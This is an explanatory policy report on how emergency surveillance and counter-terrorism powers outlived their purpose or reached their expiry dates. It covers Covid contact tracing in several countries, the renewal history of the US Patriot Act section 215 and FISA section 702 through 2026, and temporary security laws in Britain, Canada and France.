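There is no public evidence that the Shin Bet sent the texts using the records it had compiled for the health ministry, though people sometimes cite them as a misuse of Covid data. The agency could already locate phones for security purposes. Function creep in Israel went mainly from counter-terrorism to public health, and the agency still had its database when the health use ended.

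The pandemic did make it easier to challenge that database, because the contact tracing had allowed ACRI to identify the Tool. In May 2022 ACRI asked the High Court to strike down or narrow the article of law behind the programme, and the petition was still pending in July 2026. The government responded to the petition in December 2023 by publishing a draft bill that would widen the Shin Bet's powers. Cahane writes that the bill would let the agency use spyware and conduct offensive cyber operations. It would also let a ministerial committee, with the approval of the Knesset's intelligence subcommittee, grant further powers over information when existing ones fell short.

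Israel has therefore wound down Covid tracking and the legal authority for it, but not the infrastructure. It is less clear what happened to the stored data. The July 2020 law limited how long the Shin Bet and the Health Ministry could keep contact-tracing records, but the Shin Bet's internal procedures under that law are classified.

### South Korea's permanent power

South Korea already had legal powers for compulsory tracking when COVID-19 arrived. In 2015 an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), caused by a more lethal coronavirus, infected 186 people there and killed 38. Korean data protection law normally requires consent or a court warrant before anyone can obtain a person's location records. After MERS, the National Assembly amended the infectious disease law so that health authorities could demand location records, card payment records and other personal data without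 consent or a warrant.

The authorities used this power on a large scale in May 2020, after an outbreak in the nightclubs of Itaewon, a district of Seoul. Many clubbers had left false contact details or did not come forward. Phone companies gave the city a list of more than 10,000 people whose phones had connected to masts near the clubs for at least 30 minutes late at night, over about two weeks. Officials texted them, asking them to get tested.

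A phone mast covers many buildings, so the list included people who had only eaten nearby. Some of the clubs served gay customers, and news coverage had drawn attention to this, so being on the list could expose someone to suspicion at home or at work. The city offered anonymous tests, which reduced the harm from testing but did not remove anybody from the list.

One person on the list complained to the Constitutional Court about the collection of names, addresses, phone numbers and location data, according to the case summary by HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network. The court rejected the complaint on 25 April 2024, almost four years after the outbreak.

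The Korean power has no sunset clause, so health authorities can use it in the next epidemic without asking the legislature, which may never vote on it again. The law instead limits each use. Officials must notify people whose data they have collected, use the data only for infectious disease work, and destroy it when that work is done. This arrangement has an advantage over Israel's because legislators debated the rules before the emergency rather than writing them in a hurry. But the protection depends on officials destroying the data, which outsiders cannot easily check.

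Public pressure did change another part of the Korean system, the publication of where patients had been, which the law also required. In early 2020 some local governments published so much detail that neighbours could identify patients and speculate about love affairs. The National Human Rights Commission objected in March, and health officials told local governments to publish less and later to take old entries down.

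### China's health codes

China's health codes were coloured squares in a phone app. Cities and provinces ran their own versions, which combined data on test results, travel and contacts. A green code let its holder board a train or enter a shop, and a red one meant quarantine, so an official with access to the system could confine someone by turning their code red.

Officials in Henan province used Covid health codes against bank depositors in June 2022. Several rural banks there had frozen their customers' savings, and depositors were travelling to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. Many found on arrival that their codes had turned red, although they had no known exposure to Covid. Codes also turned red for depositors who had stayed at home and scanned a Zhengzhou code that someone had shared online. Depositors described what had happened on social media, and Chinese journalists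 reported the story.

Within about ten days, the city's Communist Party discipline inspectors reported that officials had ordered red codes for 1,317 depositors. The inspectors punished five officials, and the most senior lost his posts. National health officials then said that nobody could change a code's colour except for epidemic control. The government rarely admits such misconduct, and its response was quick, but it came from the party's internal discipline system. The depositors had no independent regulator to turn to, and protests over the frozen savings continued.

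The codes lost their main function in December 2022, when China abandoned its zero-Covid policy. A separate national service, the travel code, used phone-mast records to show which cities a person had recently visited. It closed on 13 December, and the three state phone companies said they would delete its data. They continued to keep the mast records that an ordinary phone network produces, so the state could rebuild a similar service.

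Local governments handled the health codes differently. The city of Wuxi announced in March 2023 that it had destroyed about a billion items of personal data, with auditors and a notary present. Guangdong closed several functions of its code and promised to delete the related data. Shanghai kept its code and turned it into a general pass for services such as hospitals, public transport and libraries. There is no public national account of what was deleted, so Wuxi's deletion can't be assumed to be typical of the country.

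Shanghai's case resembles India's Aarogya Setu. An identity code that nearly every resident already carries is too convenient for a city to give up. Using the code to borrow a library book is harmless in itself, but it keeps the infrastructure in daily use and adds to its records.

### Moscow's cameras

Moscow began using facial recognition across its street camera network shortly before the pandemic. In February 2020 the mayor announced that the city would use it to check that people arriving from China stayed in quarantine, and by mid-March police said they had caught about 200 people breaking the rules. Covid patients at home also had to install an app called Social Monitoring, which tracked their location, and send selfies through it when prompted at unpredictable times. The app led to tens of thousands of fines. Some went to people who had been asleep or too ill to respond, and the city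 cancelled some fines after complaints.

The cameras stayed in place after quarantine ended. Police used them in 2021 to find people who had attended protests supporting the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, and in 2022 to stop known activists in the metro before demonstrations began. Later they used them to look for men avoiding military service.

The pandemic was only partly to blame for this. In August 2019, police arrested Nikolay Glukhin in the metro after he had travelled on it with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. He argued that they had located him by facial recognition. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in July 2023, but Russia had left the Council of Europe by then and the cameras kept running. Quarantine gave the city a popular reason to use a system it already wanted. The system had never depended on an emergency law, so no expiry date could have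 applied to it.

### Police access to check-in data

The cases below are the best documented, and they differ in how the second use became known and what ended it.

| System | Second use | How it became known | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel: phone tracking | Warning texts near Al-Aqsa | Recipients complained | Nothing; the agency revised its guidelines |
| China: Henan health code | Red codes for bank depositors | Depositors went online and to the press | A party discipline inquiry |
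| Singapore: TraceTogether | A murder investigation | A question in parliament | A law restricting police access |
| Germany: Luca | A search for witnesses to a death | Local broadcasters | Prosecutors conceded the error |
| Western Australia: SafeWA | Two criminal investigations | The state government disclosed it | A law banning police access |
| Taiwan: text-message check-in | Locating a suspect | A judge's newspaper article | Instructions to keep the texts out of wiretaps |

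These uses became public because someone involved disclosed them or because a politician asked a question that revealed them. No regulator found any of them through a routine inspection. Other police forces may have made similar requests that nobody disclosed, so the known cases are a minimum.

**Singapore** started with the weakest protection, a promise from ministers that the data was only for contact tracing. The government launched TraceTogether, a Bluetooth app, in March 2020 and later handed out tokens that did the same job. Nearly 80 percent of residents were taking part by January 2021, when a junior minister told parliament that police could demand the data under the ordinary Criminal Procedure Code. The next day Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the technology, confirmed that police had already done so in one murder case. He said he had not been thinking of the code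 when he gave his earlier assurances.

His explanation is plausible, and most countries face the same risk. Their police have general powers to demand evidence, and these cover any new database unless a law exempts it. Australia had passed such a law for COVIDSafe eight months earlier.

In February 2021, Singapore's parliament passed a law that let police use the data only for seven classes of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and serious sexual offences. Officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison. The law restricted police use but also made it official. Users who had joined because of the original promise now had less protection than it had offered, though much more than they had under the Criminal Procedure Code.

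The government closed TraceTogether to routine use in February 2023 and said it had deleted the identifiable data from its servers. It made one exception, much like a savings clause, for data connected to the murder case, which it would keep indefinitely in case of further legal proceedings.

**Western Australia** made visitors check in at shops and other venues, usually by scanning a code with the SafeWA app. The federal ban on other uses of COVIDSafe data did not cover this state system. Police obtained SafeWA data in two investigations, including one into the December 2020 murder of a motorcycle gang leader. The state government asked police to stop, but they replied, correctly, that their access was lawful. After the request failed, the government disclosed the matter in June 2021 and rushed through a law barring police from using check-in records.

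**Germany** already had such a ban. In summer 2020, police in several states used the paper guest lists that restaurants kept for contact tracing. That November, the federal parliament restricted such lists to health purposes. Luca, a privately developed check-in app that most German states paid for, added a technical barrier by encrypting each visit so that no one could read the guest's details unless the health office and the venue both cooperated.

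Neither protection kept guests' data from the police in Mainz in late 2021. Police were looking for witnesses after a man died following a fall outside a restaurant. At their request, the local health office entered a fictitious infection in the system, which prompted the restaurant to release its data, and police contacted 21 guests. After broadcasters reported this in January 2022, prosecutors conceded that they had lacked a legal basis and apologised. The encryption had worked as designed, but it relied on the health office to report infections truthfully. Over the following months the states let their contracts with Luca end, and the company repurposed the app for restaurant payments.

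**Taiwan** avoided a central database. From May 2021, visitors to a venue scanned a code at the door, and their phone sent the venue's number in a free text to 1922, the epidemic hotline. The venue learned nothing about them, and phone companies were supposed to delete the texts after 28 days. But anyone tapping a suspect's phone would receive these texts and could look up where the suspect had been. In June 2021 a judge in Taichung wrote publicly that police had relied on such texts in an application he was reviewing. The authorities said the texts were only for epidemic control and moved to exclude them from wiretaps. The check-in requirement ended in April 2022.

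Police in Germany and Taiwan obtained the data even though the Ada Lovelace Institute's review counts Taiwan and the EU member states among the few places with robust rules. This complicates the Institute's explanation that such incidents follow from weak rules. The rules did matter afterwards, because Mainz prosecutors had to admit a breach, whereas police in Singapore and Western Australia had broken no law and could have continued until legislators intervened. Taiwan's remedy went further in one respect, because keeping texts out of wiretap records leaves investigators nothing to misuse.

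## What happened when American surveillance powers reached their expiry dates?

Most Covid tracking powers reached one or two expiry dates before the pandemic faded, but two American surveillance powers have reached 20 between them since 2005. Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act of 2001 let the FBI demand business records and became the legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The other power lets agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a warrant for each person. Congress extended or replaced the powers on 16 of those dates and let them lapse on four, in 2008, 2015, 2020 and 2026. Only the 2015 lapse interrupted a large programme, for about a month.

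### The Patriot Act's first deadline

The Bush administration's draft of the Patriot Act had no expiry dates. Members of the House of Representatives insisted on them, and the final law set 16 surveillance provisions to expire after a little over four years. One of these, section 215, let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, to order anyone to hand over "any tangible things" for a terrorism or espionage investigation. Before 2001, such orders had covered only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental firms.

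In December 2005 senators from both parties blocked the renewal bill because they wanted stronger privacy protections. On the morning of the vote, the *New York Times* revealed that the president had been wiretapping Americans' international communications without warrants, and at least one senator said the news decided his vote. Congress passed two short extensions and then, in March 2006, a replacement law that made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent. The sunset clause therefore led to only one renewal debate for most of the original provisions.

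Section 215, the roving wiretap provision and a 2004 "lone wolf" power all got new expiry dates. Roving wiretaps follow a suspect from phone to phone. The lone wolf power covers monitoring a foreigner suspected of terrorism who has no known link to a group.

| Expiry date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2005 | Moved the date to 3 February 2006 |
| 3 February 2006 | Moved the date to 10 March 2006 |
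| 10 March 2006 | Made 14 provisions permanent; moved the rest to the end of 2009 |
| 31 December 2009 | Moved the date to 28 February 2010, in a defence spending law |
| 28 February 2010 | Moved the date by a year, with no changes |
| 28 February 2011 | Moved the date to 27 May 2011 |
| 27 May 2011 | Moved the date to 1 June 2015, with no changes |
| 1 June 2015 | Let the provisions lapse; restored them on 2 June and banned bulk collection |
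| 15 December 2019 | Moved the date to 15 March 2020, in a stopgap spending law |
| 15 March 2020 | Let the provisions lapse and has not restored them |

### Phone records in bulk

The sunset debate led Congress to add a safeguard to section 215 in the 2006 law, which required the FBI to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records it wanted were relevant to an authorised investigation. Eleven weeks later, the surveillance court accepted the government's argument that practically all American phone records met this test, because analysts could find unknown terrorists only by searching the whole set. The new safeguard thus became the legal basis for a programme that the National Security Agency (NSA) had run since 2001 on the president's authority alone.

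Phone companies gave the NSA daily records of which number had called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years. An analyst started with a number that had a suspected link to terrorism, and could then look at its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, calculated in 2014 that if every number had 75 contacts, a single search would reach more than 420,000 numbers.

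Congress extended section 215 four times between December 2009 and May 2011 without changing it, and many members can't have known what they were extending. The Justice Department wrote classified briefing papers for them, but the House Intelligence Committee did not share the 2011 paper with the rest of the House, which had just gained many new members. Senator Ron Wyden knew about the programme but could not describe it in public. He warned the Senate that Americans would be angry when they found out how their government had interpreted the law.

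The NSA's bulk collection of phone records became public in June 2013, when *The Guardian* published a court order that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. In January 2014 the oversight board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to a Somali militant group, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. The board concluded, by three votes to two, that section 215 did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it.

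A bill to end the NSA's bulk collection of phone records fell two votes short in the Senate in November 2014. A federal appeals court later ruled that section 215 of the Patriot Act did not permit bulk collection. Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015. Senate leaders wanted a plain extension, but Senator Rand Paul used the chamber's rules to block even a brief one. Section 215 lapsed, and the NSA switched off the collection because the latest court order authorising it ran out at the same time. On 2 June Congress passed a bill similar to the one that had failed, the USA Freedom Act, and it became law.

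Under the new law the records stayed with the phone companies, and the NSA could request only those within two steps of a specific suspect. It also gave the NSA 180 days to change systems. The court approved a restart of bulk collection on 29 June, and it ended for good that November. The NSA kept the old records for a few more months to test the new system, and had to preserve some for longer as evidence in lawsuits against it.

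The replacement cost a lot for what it produced. The oversight board reported in 2020 that it had cost $100 million between 2015 and 2019. The NSA wrote 15 intelligence reports from the records, and 13 of them contained nothing the FBI did not have from other sources. Of the other two, one led the FBI to check on a person and take no further action, and the other led to a foreign intelligence investigation. Phone companies had also sent records that the NSA had no right to hold, so in 2018 it deleted three years of records. It stopped using the system early in 2019. That August, the administration still asked Congress to make the power permanent, in case it became useful later.

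Section 215's best-known use had already ended when the section lapsed again in March 2020. Both chambers passed renewals with different reforms, but the House dropped the bill after President Trump threatened a veto in May. After the lapse, the FBI could demand records only from the short list of businesses covered before 2001, except in older cases covered by the savings clause.

### A secret programme with a 45-day limit

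The power to collect foreigners' messages began without a statute. In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect international calls and emails without court orders when it suspected that one party had links to terrorism. Each authorisation lasted about 45 days. Before every renewal, intelligence officials assessed the terrorist threat in writing and the attorney general certified that the programme was lawful. Bush said in December 2005 that he had renewed the programme more than 30 times.

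On paper this was a much tighter deadline than any that Congress has set. But the president both used the power and decided whether to renew it, and the officials who wrote the threat assessments knew they would be used to support renewal. The certification requirement produced one serious check, in March 2004, when the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to sign because he thought part of the programme was unlawful. Bush renewed it without his signature, but stopped the bulk collection of internet records after senior officials at the Justice Department and the FBI prepared to resign. Four months later the surveillance court allowed that collection under a different law.

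After the newspaper report of 2005, the administration sought the court's approval for the rest. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) reports that in January 2007 the court approved surveillance in which the government decided which people met the test. When that order came up for renewal in May, the court insisted on deciding each case itself. The administration told Congress that this took too many resources and left a gap in its intelligence.

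Congress responded in August with the Protect America Act, which was set to expire after 180 days. It allowed the attorney general to authorise collection aimed at people abroad for up to a year at a time, so surveillance could continue after the Act expired. Congress extended the Act by 15 days, then let it lapse in February 2008 because House leaders objected to giving phone companies immunity from lawsuits over the secret programme. Collection continued under the existing authorisations until July, when Congress passed section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and granted the immunity.

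| Expiry date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2008 | Extended the Protect America Act by 15 days |
| 16 February 2008 | Let the Act lapse; passed section 702 in July |
| 31 December 2012 | Moved the date to the end of 2017, with no changes |
| 31 December 2017 | Moved the date to 19 January 2018 |
| 19 January 2018 | Renewed to the end of 2023, with new rules for searching the data |
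| 31 December 2023 | Moved the date to 19 April 2024, in the annual defence law |
| 19 April 2024 | Renewed for two years, just after midnight, with many changes |
| 20 April 2026 | Moved the date to 30 April |
| 30 April 2026 | Moved the date to 12 June |
| 12 June 2026 | Let section 702 lapse |

### How a certification outlives the statute

Under section 702, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification that sets out whom the agencies may target, what they must do with Americans' messages they collect incidentally, and who may search the results. Once the surveillance court has approved these rules for the year, the government directs companies to hand over its targets' messages. The court does not approve individual targets, so analysts can presumably keep adding them while the certification lasts.

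The government can therefore protect itself by going to court shortly before the statute expires. Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*, written by lawyers who advise communications companies, describes this as past practice. According to the Brennan Center, the 2026 approval came on 17 March, when section 702 was five weeks from expiring, so 278 days of the approval remained after the lapse.

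Some lawmakers doubted that this was safe. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said the theory had "never been tested in court", as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported. His Republican counterpart, Rick Crawford, worried that companies would lose their protection from lawsuits and stop cooperating.

A court had considered a very similar question in 2008. Yahoo refused to obey a directive under the Protect America Act, and the Act lapsed before the surveillance court ruled. In April, Judge Reggie Walton held that the directive was still binding and ordered Yahoo to comply, and an appeal panel upheld the order that August, according to the campaign group Demand Progress. The Congressional Research Service notes, however, that the appeal judges did not address whether the lapse had ended the court's power over the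 directive. The precedent therefore comes from one judge and concerns an earlier law. But the wording of the current clause is at least as strong, and it expressly preserves the companies' protection from lawsuits. A company that refuses an order to comply risks fines of $250,000 a day.

After March 2027, individual court orders would replace the certification, and the government would have to show probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, so most of the programme could not continue in that form. On 6 June 2026, shortly before the lapse, the Republican chairs of two Senate committees asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies look for other ways to collect the same information and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Under such an order,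 the programme would rest on the president's authority, much as it did in 2001.

### From April to December 2026

Section 702 did not lapse in April 2026, although it came close twice. The main dispute was whether the FBI should need a warrant before searching the collected messages for an American's name or email address. Republican defectors in the House defeated a five-year renewal and then the 18-month renewal President Trump had demanded, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Congress instead extended the law for ten days.

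On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal. The bill did not require warrants, but the FBI would have had to justify each search for an American in writing, and anyone who deliberately misused the system could have been jailed for up to five years. It had no chance in the Senate because Republican hardliners had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, according to Michigan Public's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). The next day Congress instead postponed the expiry date to 12 June.

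Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official and political loyalist, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had supported section 702 for years refused to extend it while he was due to take charge of the agencies. A procedural vote failed in the Senate on 5 June, and on 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. The statute was automatically repealed the next day.

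Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told Fortune (2026) that the country was "taking a chance", though not necessarily heading for disaster. Five months later Congress had still not acted. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, and the new members were due to take their seats in January. Supporters of section 702 hoped to restore it before then, possibly by attaching it to the annual defence bill. Himes told a reporter that if Congress waited, "it's going to be a very different 702". *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes this remark as evidence that the hurry was meant to avoid reform. More than 25 civil society groups opposed using the defence bill. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), Wyden said he had never felt so close to real reform. In mid-November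 negotiators had not decided whether to include section 702 in the bill.

### Reform or routine renewal?

*The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) uses section 702 as its main example of a sunset clause that works. Presidents veto limits on their own powers, so repealing a permanent power usually takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. When a power has an expiry date, the executive has to explain how it uses the power and win a majority to renew it. Lauenroth contrasts section 702 with the 2001 authorisation to use military force against those behind the September 11 attacks. That authorisation has no expiry date, and presidents have stretched it to cover new enemies while Congress has avoided voting on it.

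In June 2026 the expiry date let a simple majority of one chamber end a power that the president wanted to keep, because there was no bill for him to veto. The Congressional Research Service finds that Congress has generally changed section 702 through renewals. In 2018 Congress required rules for searching the data. In 2024 it permanently banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target, and it wrote into law the FBI's duty to get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before searching the data for an American. In a fact sheet, Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee counted more than 50 reforms in the 2024 law.

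The results are hard to judge from that number alone. The FBI reported nearly 3 million searches for Americans' data in 2021, 119,383 in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The largest fall came before the 2024 law, after the FBI changed its own systems and procedures. The deadline may have encouraged those changes, since officials knew they would soon have to ask for a renewal. The recent figures are also incomplete. According to the Brennan Center's account of a March 2025 court opinion, Justice Department overseers learned in August 2024 that the FBI had a filtering tool that ran searches without counting them. Goitein (2026), who directs the Brennan Center's work on national security, told Congress that the true number could be much higher.

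Congress has also often renewed surveillance powers routinely. In 2012 it extended section 702 for five years without changes, and the Senate voted down an amendment that would have required a rough estimate of how many Americans' messages the agencies had collected. The number of targets has almost quadrupled since 2013, when the government reported 89,138. Renewal bills have both widened and narrowed the power. The 2024 law added countering drug trafficking to the purposes of collection, and it extended the duty to assist to any service provider with access to equipment carrying communications, apart from a few exceptions such as hotels and restaurants.

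Emily Berman, a law professor, doubts that sunset clauses restrain counter-terrorism powers at all. Critics of temporary laws also argue that an expiry date makes legislators more willing to grant sweeping powers. Lauenroth replies that these critics have shown only a correlation. The reply is fair, since Congress might have passed the Patriot Act in October 2001 even without a sunset clause.

His claim that deadlines make the executive more open is weaker. The two most important disclosures, in 2005 and 2013, came from leaks. Congress extended section 215 four times while most of the public, and many of its own members, did not know about bulk collection. The deadlines became useful once bulk collection was public. The best evidence for this is that reform failed in November 2014 but passed the following June, although the appeals court's ruling in between also helped. Without the expiry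 date, opponents of reform could have blocked the bill again and kept section 215 as it was.

Lauenroth concedes that Congress may be too dysfunctional to renew a power it needs, but regards this as an ordinary risk of democracy. Two versions of that risk arose in 2026, after he wrote. Refusing to extend a surveillance power because of who will run it is a defensible decision about the power itself, but losing a renewal to a dispute over digital currency is not.

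Savings clauses make such accidents less dangerous, but they also weaken the deadline. In 2015 the collection stopped when the statute expired, and Congress passed a reform within two days. Collection continued after the lapses in 2008 and 2026, and Congress left the gap open for nearly five months in 2008 and almost six so far in 2026. Legislators had little reason to compromise quickly while the agencies were still receiving the messages, though three lapses can't prove a rule and other disputes were involved each time.

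## How did temporary security laws fare in Britain, Canada and France?

In the United States, a few determined legislators have sometimes ended a surveillance power that the president wanted to keep. British governments nearly always have a majority in the House of Commons, and French governments usually had one in parliament until 2022, so ministers in both countries could expect to win renewal votes. Of the nine temporary measures below, four ended up in permanent law. Only two lapsed on an expiry date and were not revived.

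Several of these measures concern arrest and detention rather than technology, but they show what the same parliaments do when a deadline arrives.

| Measure | First expiry date | What happened next | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: terrorism act of 1974 | May 1975 | Renewals and new versions for 26 years | Permanent law |
| Britain: detention without trial, 2001 | March 2003 | Two renewals, then a court defeat | Control orders replaced it in 2005 |
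| Britain: 28-day detention before charge, 2006 | July 2007 | Renewals until 2010 | Lapsed in January 2011 |
| Britain: data retention act, 2014 | December 2016 | No renewal | Permanent law |
| Britain: Coronavirus Act, 2020 | March 2022 | Six more months for a few provisions | Expired |
| Canada: two investigative powers, 2001 | March 2007 | Parliament refused to renew them | Lapsed, then returned in 2013 |
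| France: state of emergency, 2015 | November 2015 | Six extensions | Main powers now in permanent law |
| France: algorithms on networks, 2015 | December 2018 | Two extensions | Permanent law |
| France: AI video surveillance, 2023 | March 2025 | Lapsed for almost a year, then two extensions | Authorised until the end of 2030 |

### Britain's "temporary" terrorism act

In November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law. It let ministers ban organisations and bar suspects from Great Britain, and let police hold people for up to a week without charge. The Home Secretary, Roy Jenkins, called the powers draconian. They were due to expire after six months.

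Parliament renewed the Act every six months at first and later every year, and it passed new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989. Lord Jellicoe, who reviewed the law for the government in 1983, thought "temporary" had come to sound hollow and recommended removing it from the title, but Parliament kept it. Labour voted against renewal for years while in opposition, but in 2000 a Labour government passed the permanent Terrorism Act, which kept most of the powers and applied them to terrorism of every kind. One exception was the power to bar suspects from Great Britain, which ministers let lapse in 1998, during the Northern Ireland peace process.

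After the attacks of September 2001, a new act let the Home Secretary detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial if Britain could not deport them, usually because they risked torture at home. The power was due to expire after 15 months, but Parliament renewed it in 2003 and 2004. In December 2004 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by eight to one that it breached human rights law, mainly because it applied only to foreigners although some British citizens posed the same threat.

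The ruling freed nobody, because British courts can declare an act incompatible with human rights but cannot strike it down. But the government could not simply wait, because the power was due to expire again in March 2005 and ministers would have had to ask Parliament to renew something the Law Lords had just condemned. They replaced detention without trial with control orders, which applied to citizens and foreigners alike and could include curfews, electronic tags and bans on using phones or the internet. The House of Lords pushed for an expiry clause during a sitting of more than 30 hours, but settled for annual renewal.

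### Who turned up to renew the powers?

Attendance at the renewal debates was often very low. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*, from a project on how Britain reviews its counter-terrorism laws, reports that only four members of the House of Lords spoke in the 2003 debate on detention without trial, including the minister who had proposed the renewal. Thirteen members of the House of Commons attended the first renewal debate on control orders in 2006. Parliamentary procedure often limits such debates to an hour and a half, but in 2016 a Commons committee spent only 32 minutes on whether to renew the successor to control orders for another five years.

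The project blames a lack of information as well as a lack of time. In 2009 Parliament debated whether police could keep holding terrorism suspects for 28 days before charging them. The Conservative peer Baroness Neville-Jones said she could not support a change on the basis of a "short and incomplete debate, uninformed about the current terrorist threat". In the 2016 committee, a new MP, Richard Arkless, said he had expected to hear how the measures had worked over the previous five years but had not.

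These are selected examples, not a count of every debate, and a poorly attended debate may only mean that everyone knew the result in advance. The 28-day power shows that a renewal procedure can still matter after several weak debates. The coalition government that took office in May 2010, with Neville-Jones as security minister, renewed the power for only six months while it reviewed counter-terrorism law. It then let the power lapse in January 2011 simply by not asking for another renewal, and the limit fell back to 14 days, though ministers kept a draft bill ready in case police needed 28 days again.

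### A data law passed in a week

Britain's clearest case of an emergency technology power is the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014 (DRIPA). British rules had required phone and internet companies to keep their customers' metadata. In April 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the European directive those rules were based on. The government waited three months, then announced an emergency bill on 10 July. The House of Commons completed all its stages in one day, and it became law on 17 July. DRIPA let the Home Secretary order companies to keep metadata for up to a year, and it was due to expire on 31 December 2016.

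Four years earlier, ministers had responded to a similar defeat in much the same way. In January 2010 the Supreme Court struck down orders that froze the assets of terrorism suspects. Parliament passed a stopgap act within weeks. The act was due to expire on 31 December 2010, and Molloy cites it in *COVID-19, Emergency Legislation, and Sunset Clauses* as an example of a law with a fixed end date. A permanent act replaced it two weeks before that date.

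DRIPA's expiry date allowed time for a proper debate. The Act required the government's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, David Anderson, to examine surveillance powers as a whole, and he reported in June 2015. Ministers published a draft bill that November, and three parliamentary committees studied it. The resulting Investigatory Powers Act 2016 required a judge to approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants. But it also made the data retention powers permanent and extended them to records of which internet services a device had connected to. Parliament had a real say in the form of the new law, but ministers never planned to let the retention powers end.

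The replacement also weakened the effect of a legal challenge. Two MPs, David Davis and Tom Watson, had challenged DRIPA in court, and on 21 December 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that EU law did not allow countries to make companies keep everyone's records indiscriminately. DRIPA expired ten days later. The new Act contained a similar power, so campaigners had to bring a second case. They won in part in 2018, and the government had to amend the Act.

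### The Coronavirus Act runs out

UK ministers could have responded to the pandemic under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, whose emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, but they chose to bring in the Coronavirus Act 2020. Among other things, the new Act let police detain people who might be infectious, and let ministers extend by up to a year in total the time that some fingerprints and DNA profiles could be kept for national security.

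The government easily won the Act's six-monthly votes. MPs voted to keep it by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and approved it without a formal vote that October. The first debate lasted only 90 minutes, but MPs did attend. The problem this time was that each motion covered all the temporary provisions together. By March 2021 prosecutors had found that every charge they had reviewed under the Act was a mistake, but MPs could not remove the detention power without also ending help for courts and hospitals. A defeat would not have ended the lockdowns either, because the stay-at-home rules rested mostly on a 1984 public health act that has no expiry date.

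Most of the temporary powers still in force expired at the two-year limit in March 2022, when the government was lifting its remaining Covid restrictions and had little reason to keep those powers. Ministers extended a few for six months, mainly to allow remote court hearings, and Parliament made similar arrangements for courts permanent.

Scotland's own coronavirus act had a stricter clause. As Prospect explained in April 2020, the Scottish Parliament could extend the act twice, by six months each time, up to an "absolute limit" of 18 months. In June 2021, as that limit approached, the parliament passed a new act that kept many of the powers until March 2022 and allowed a further six-month extension. Another act later made some public health powers permanent. Ministers could not extend the powers past the limit on their own, but the parliament could do so by passing another law.

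### Canada lets two powers go

Canada's Anti-terrorism Act of December 2001 contained two powers that worried civil liberties groups. The first let a judge make someone answer questions about a terrorist offence without any charge against them. The second let police arrest a person to prevent an attack, and a judge could then impose conditions on their release for up to a year. Both powers would expire in early 2007 unless the two houses of parliament agreed to extend them, for up to five years at a time.

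In February 2007 the Conservative government moved to extend the powers for three more years. It held only a minority of seats and lost by 159 votes to 124. According to Prospect, the opposition included the Liberals, who had been in government when the Act passed. The lapse made little difference to the police, who had never used the preventive arrest power. They had once obtained an order for compulsory questioning, over the 1985 bombing of an Air India flight, but the questioning never took place.

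The government introduced several bills to restore the powers, but none passed until after the Conservatives won a majority in 2011. Parliament passed the new law in April 2013, days after the Boston Marathon bombing and the arrest of two men accused of plotting to derail a passenger train in Canada. The Canadian Senate had approved the bill the year before, so the attack and the arrests affected the timing more than the outcome. The restored powers had another five-year limit. In 2019 a Liberal government repealed compulsory questioning and narrowed preventive arrest.

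Without the expiry clause, the powers probably would not have ended in 2007, because the opposition parties would have had to agree on a repeal bill and get it through the Senate as well.

### France's emergency becomes ordinary law

A French law of January 2006 let counter-terrorism police obtain phone and internet records without a judge's approval until the end of 2008. Parliament extended the power to 2012 and then to 2015, and replaced it with a permanent one before the last deadline. The 2006 law therefore had a sunset clause, although *Report on Legal Understandings of Impact, Legitimacy and Effectiveness in Counter-Terrorism*, by Vermeulen, Deering and McCarthy, concluded from a search of a United Nations database of terrorism laws that Britain was the only European country to use sunset clauses in them.

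On the night of 13 November 2015, as gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris, President François Hollande declared a state of emergency. It allowed officials to search homes and confine people to their towns without first asking a judge. Under French law, a state of emergency ends after 12 days unless parliament extends it, and parliament extended this one six times.

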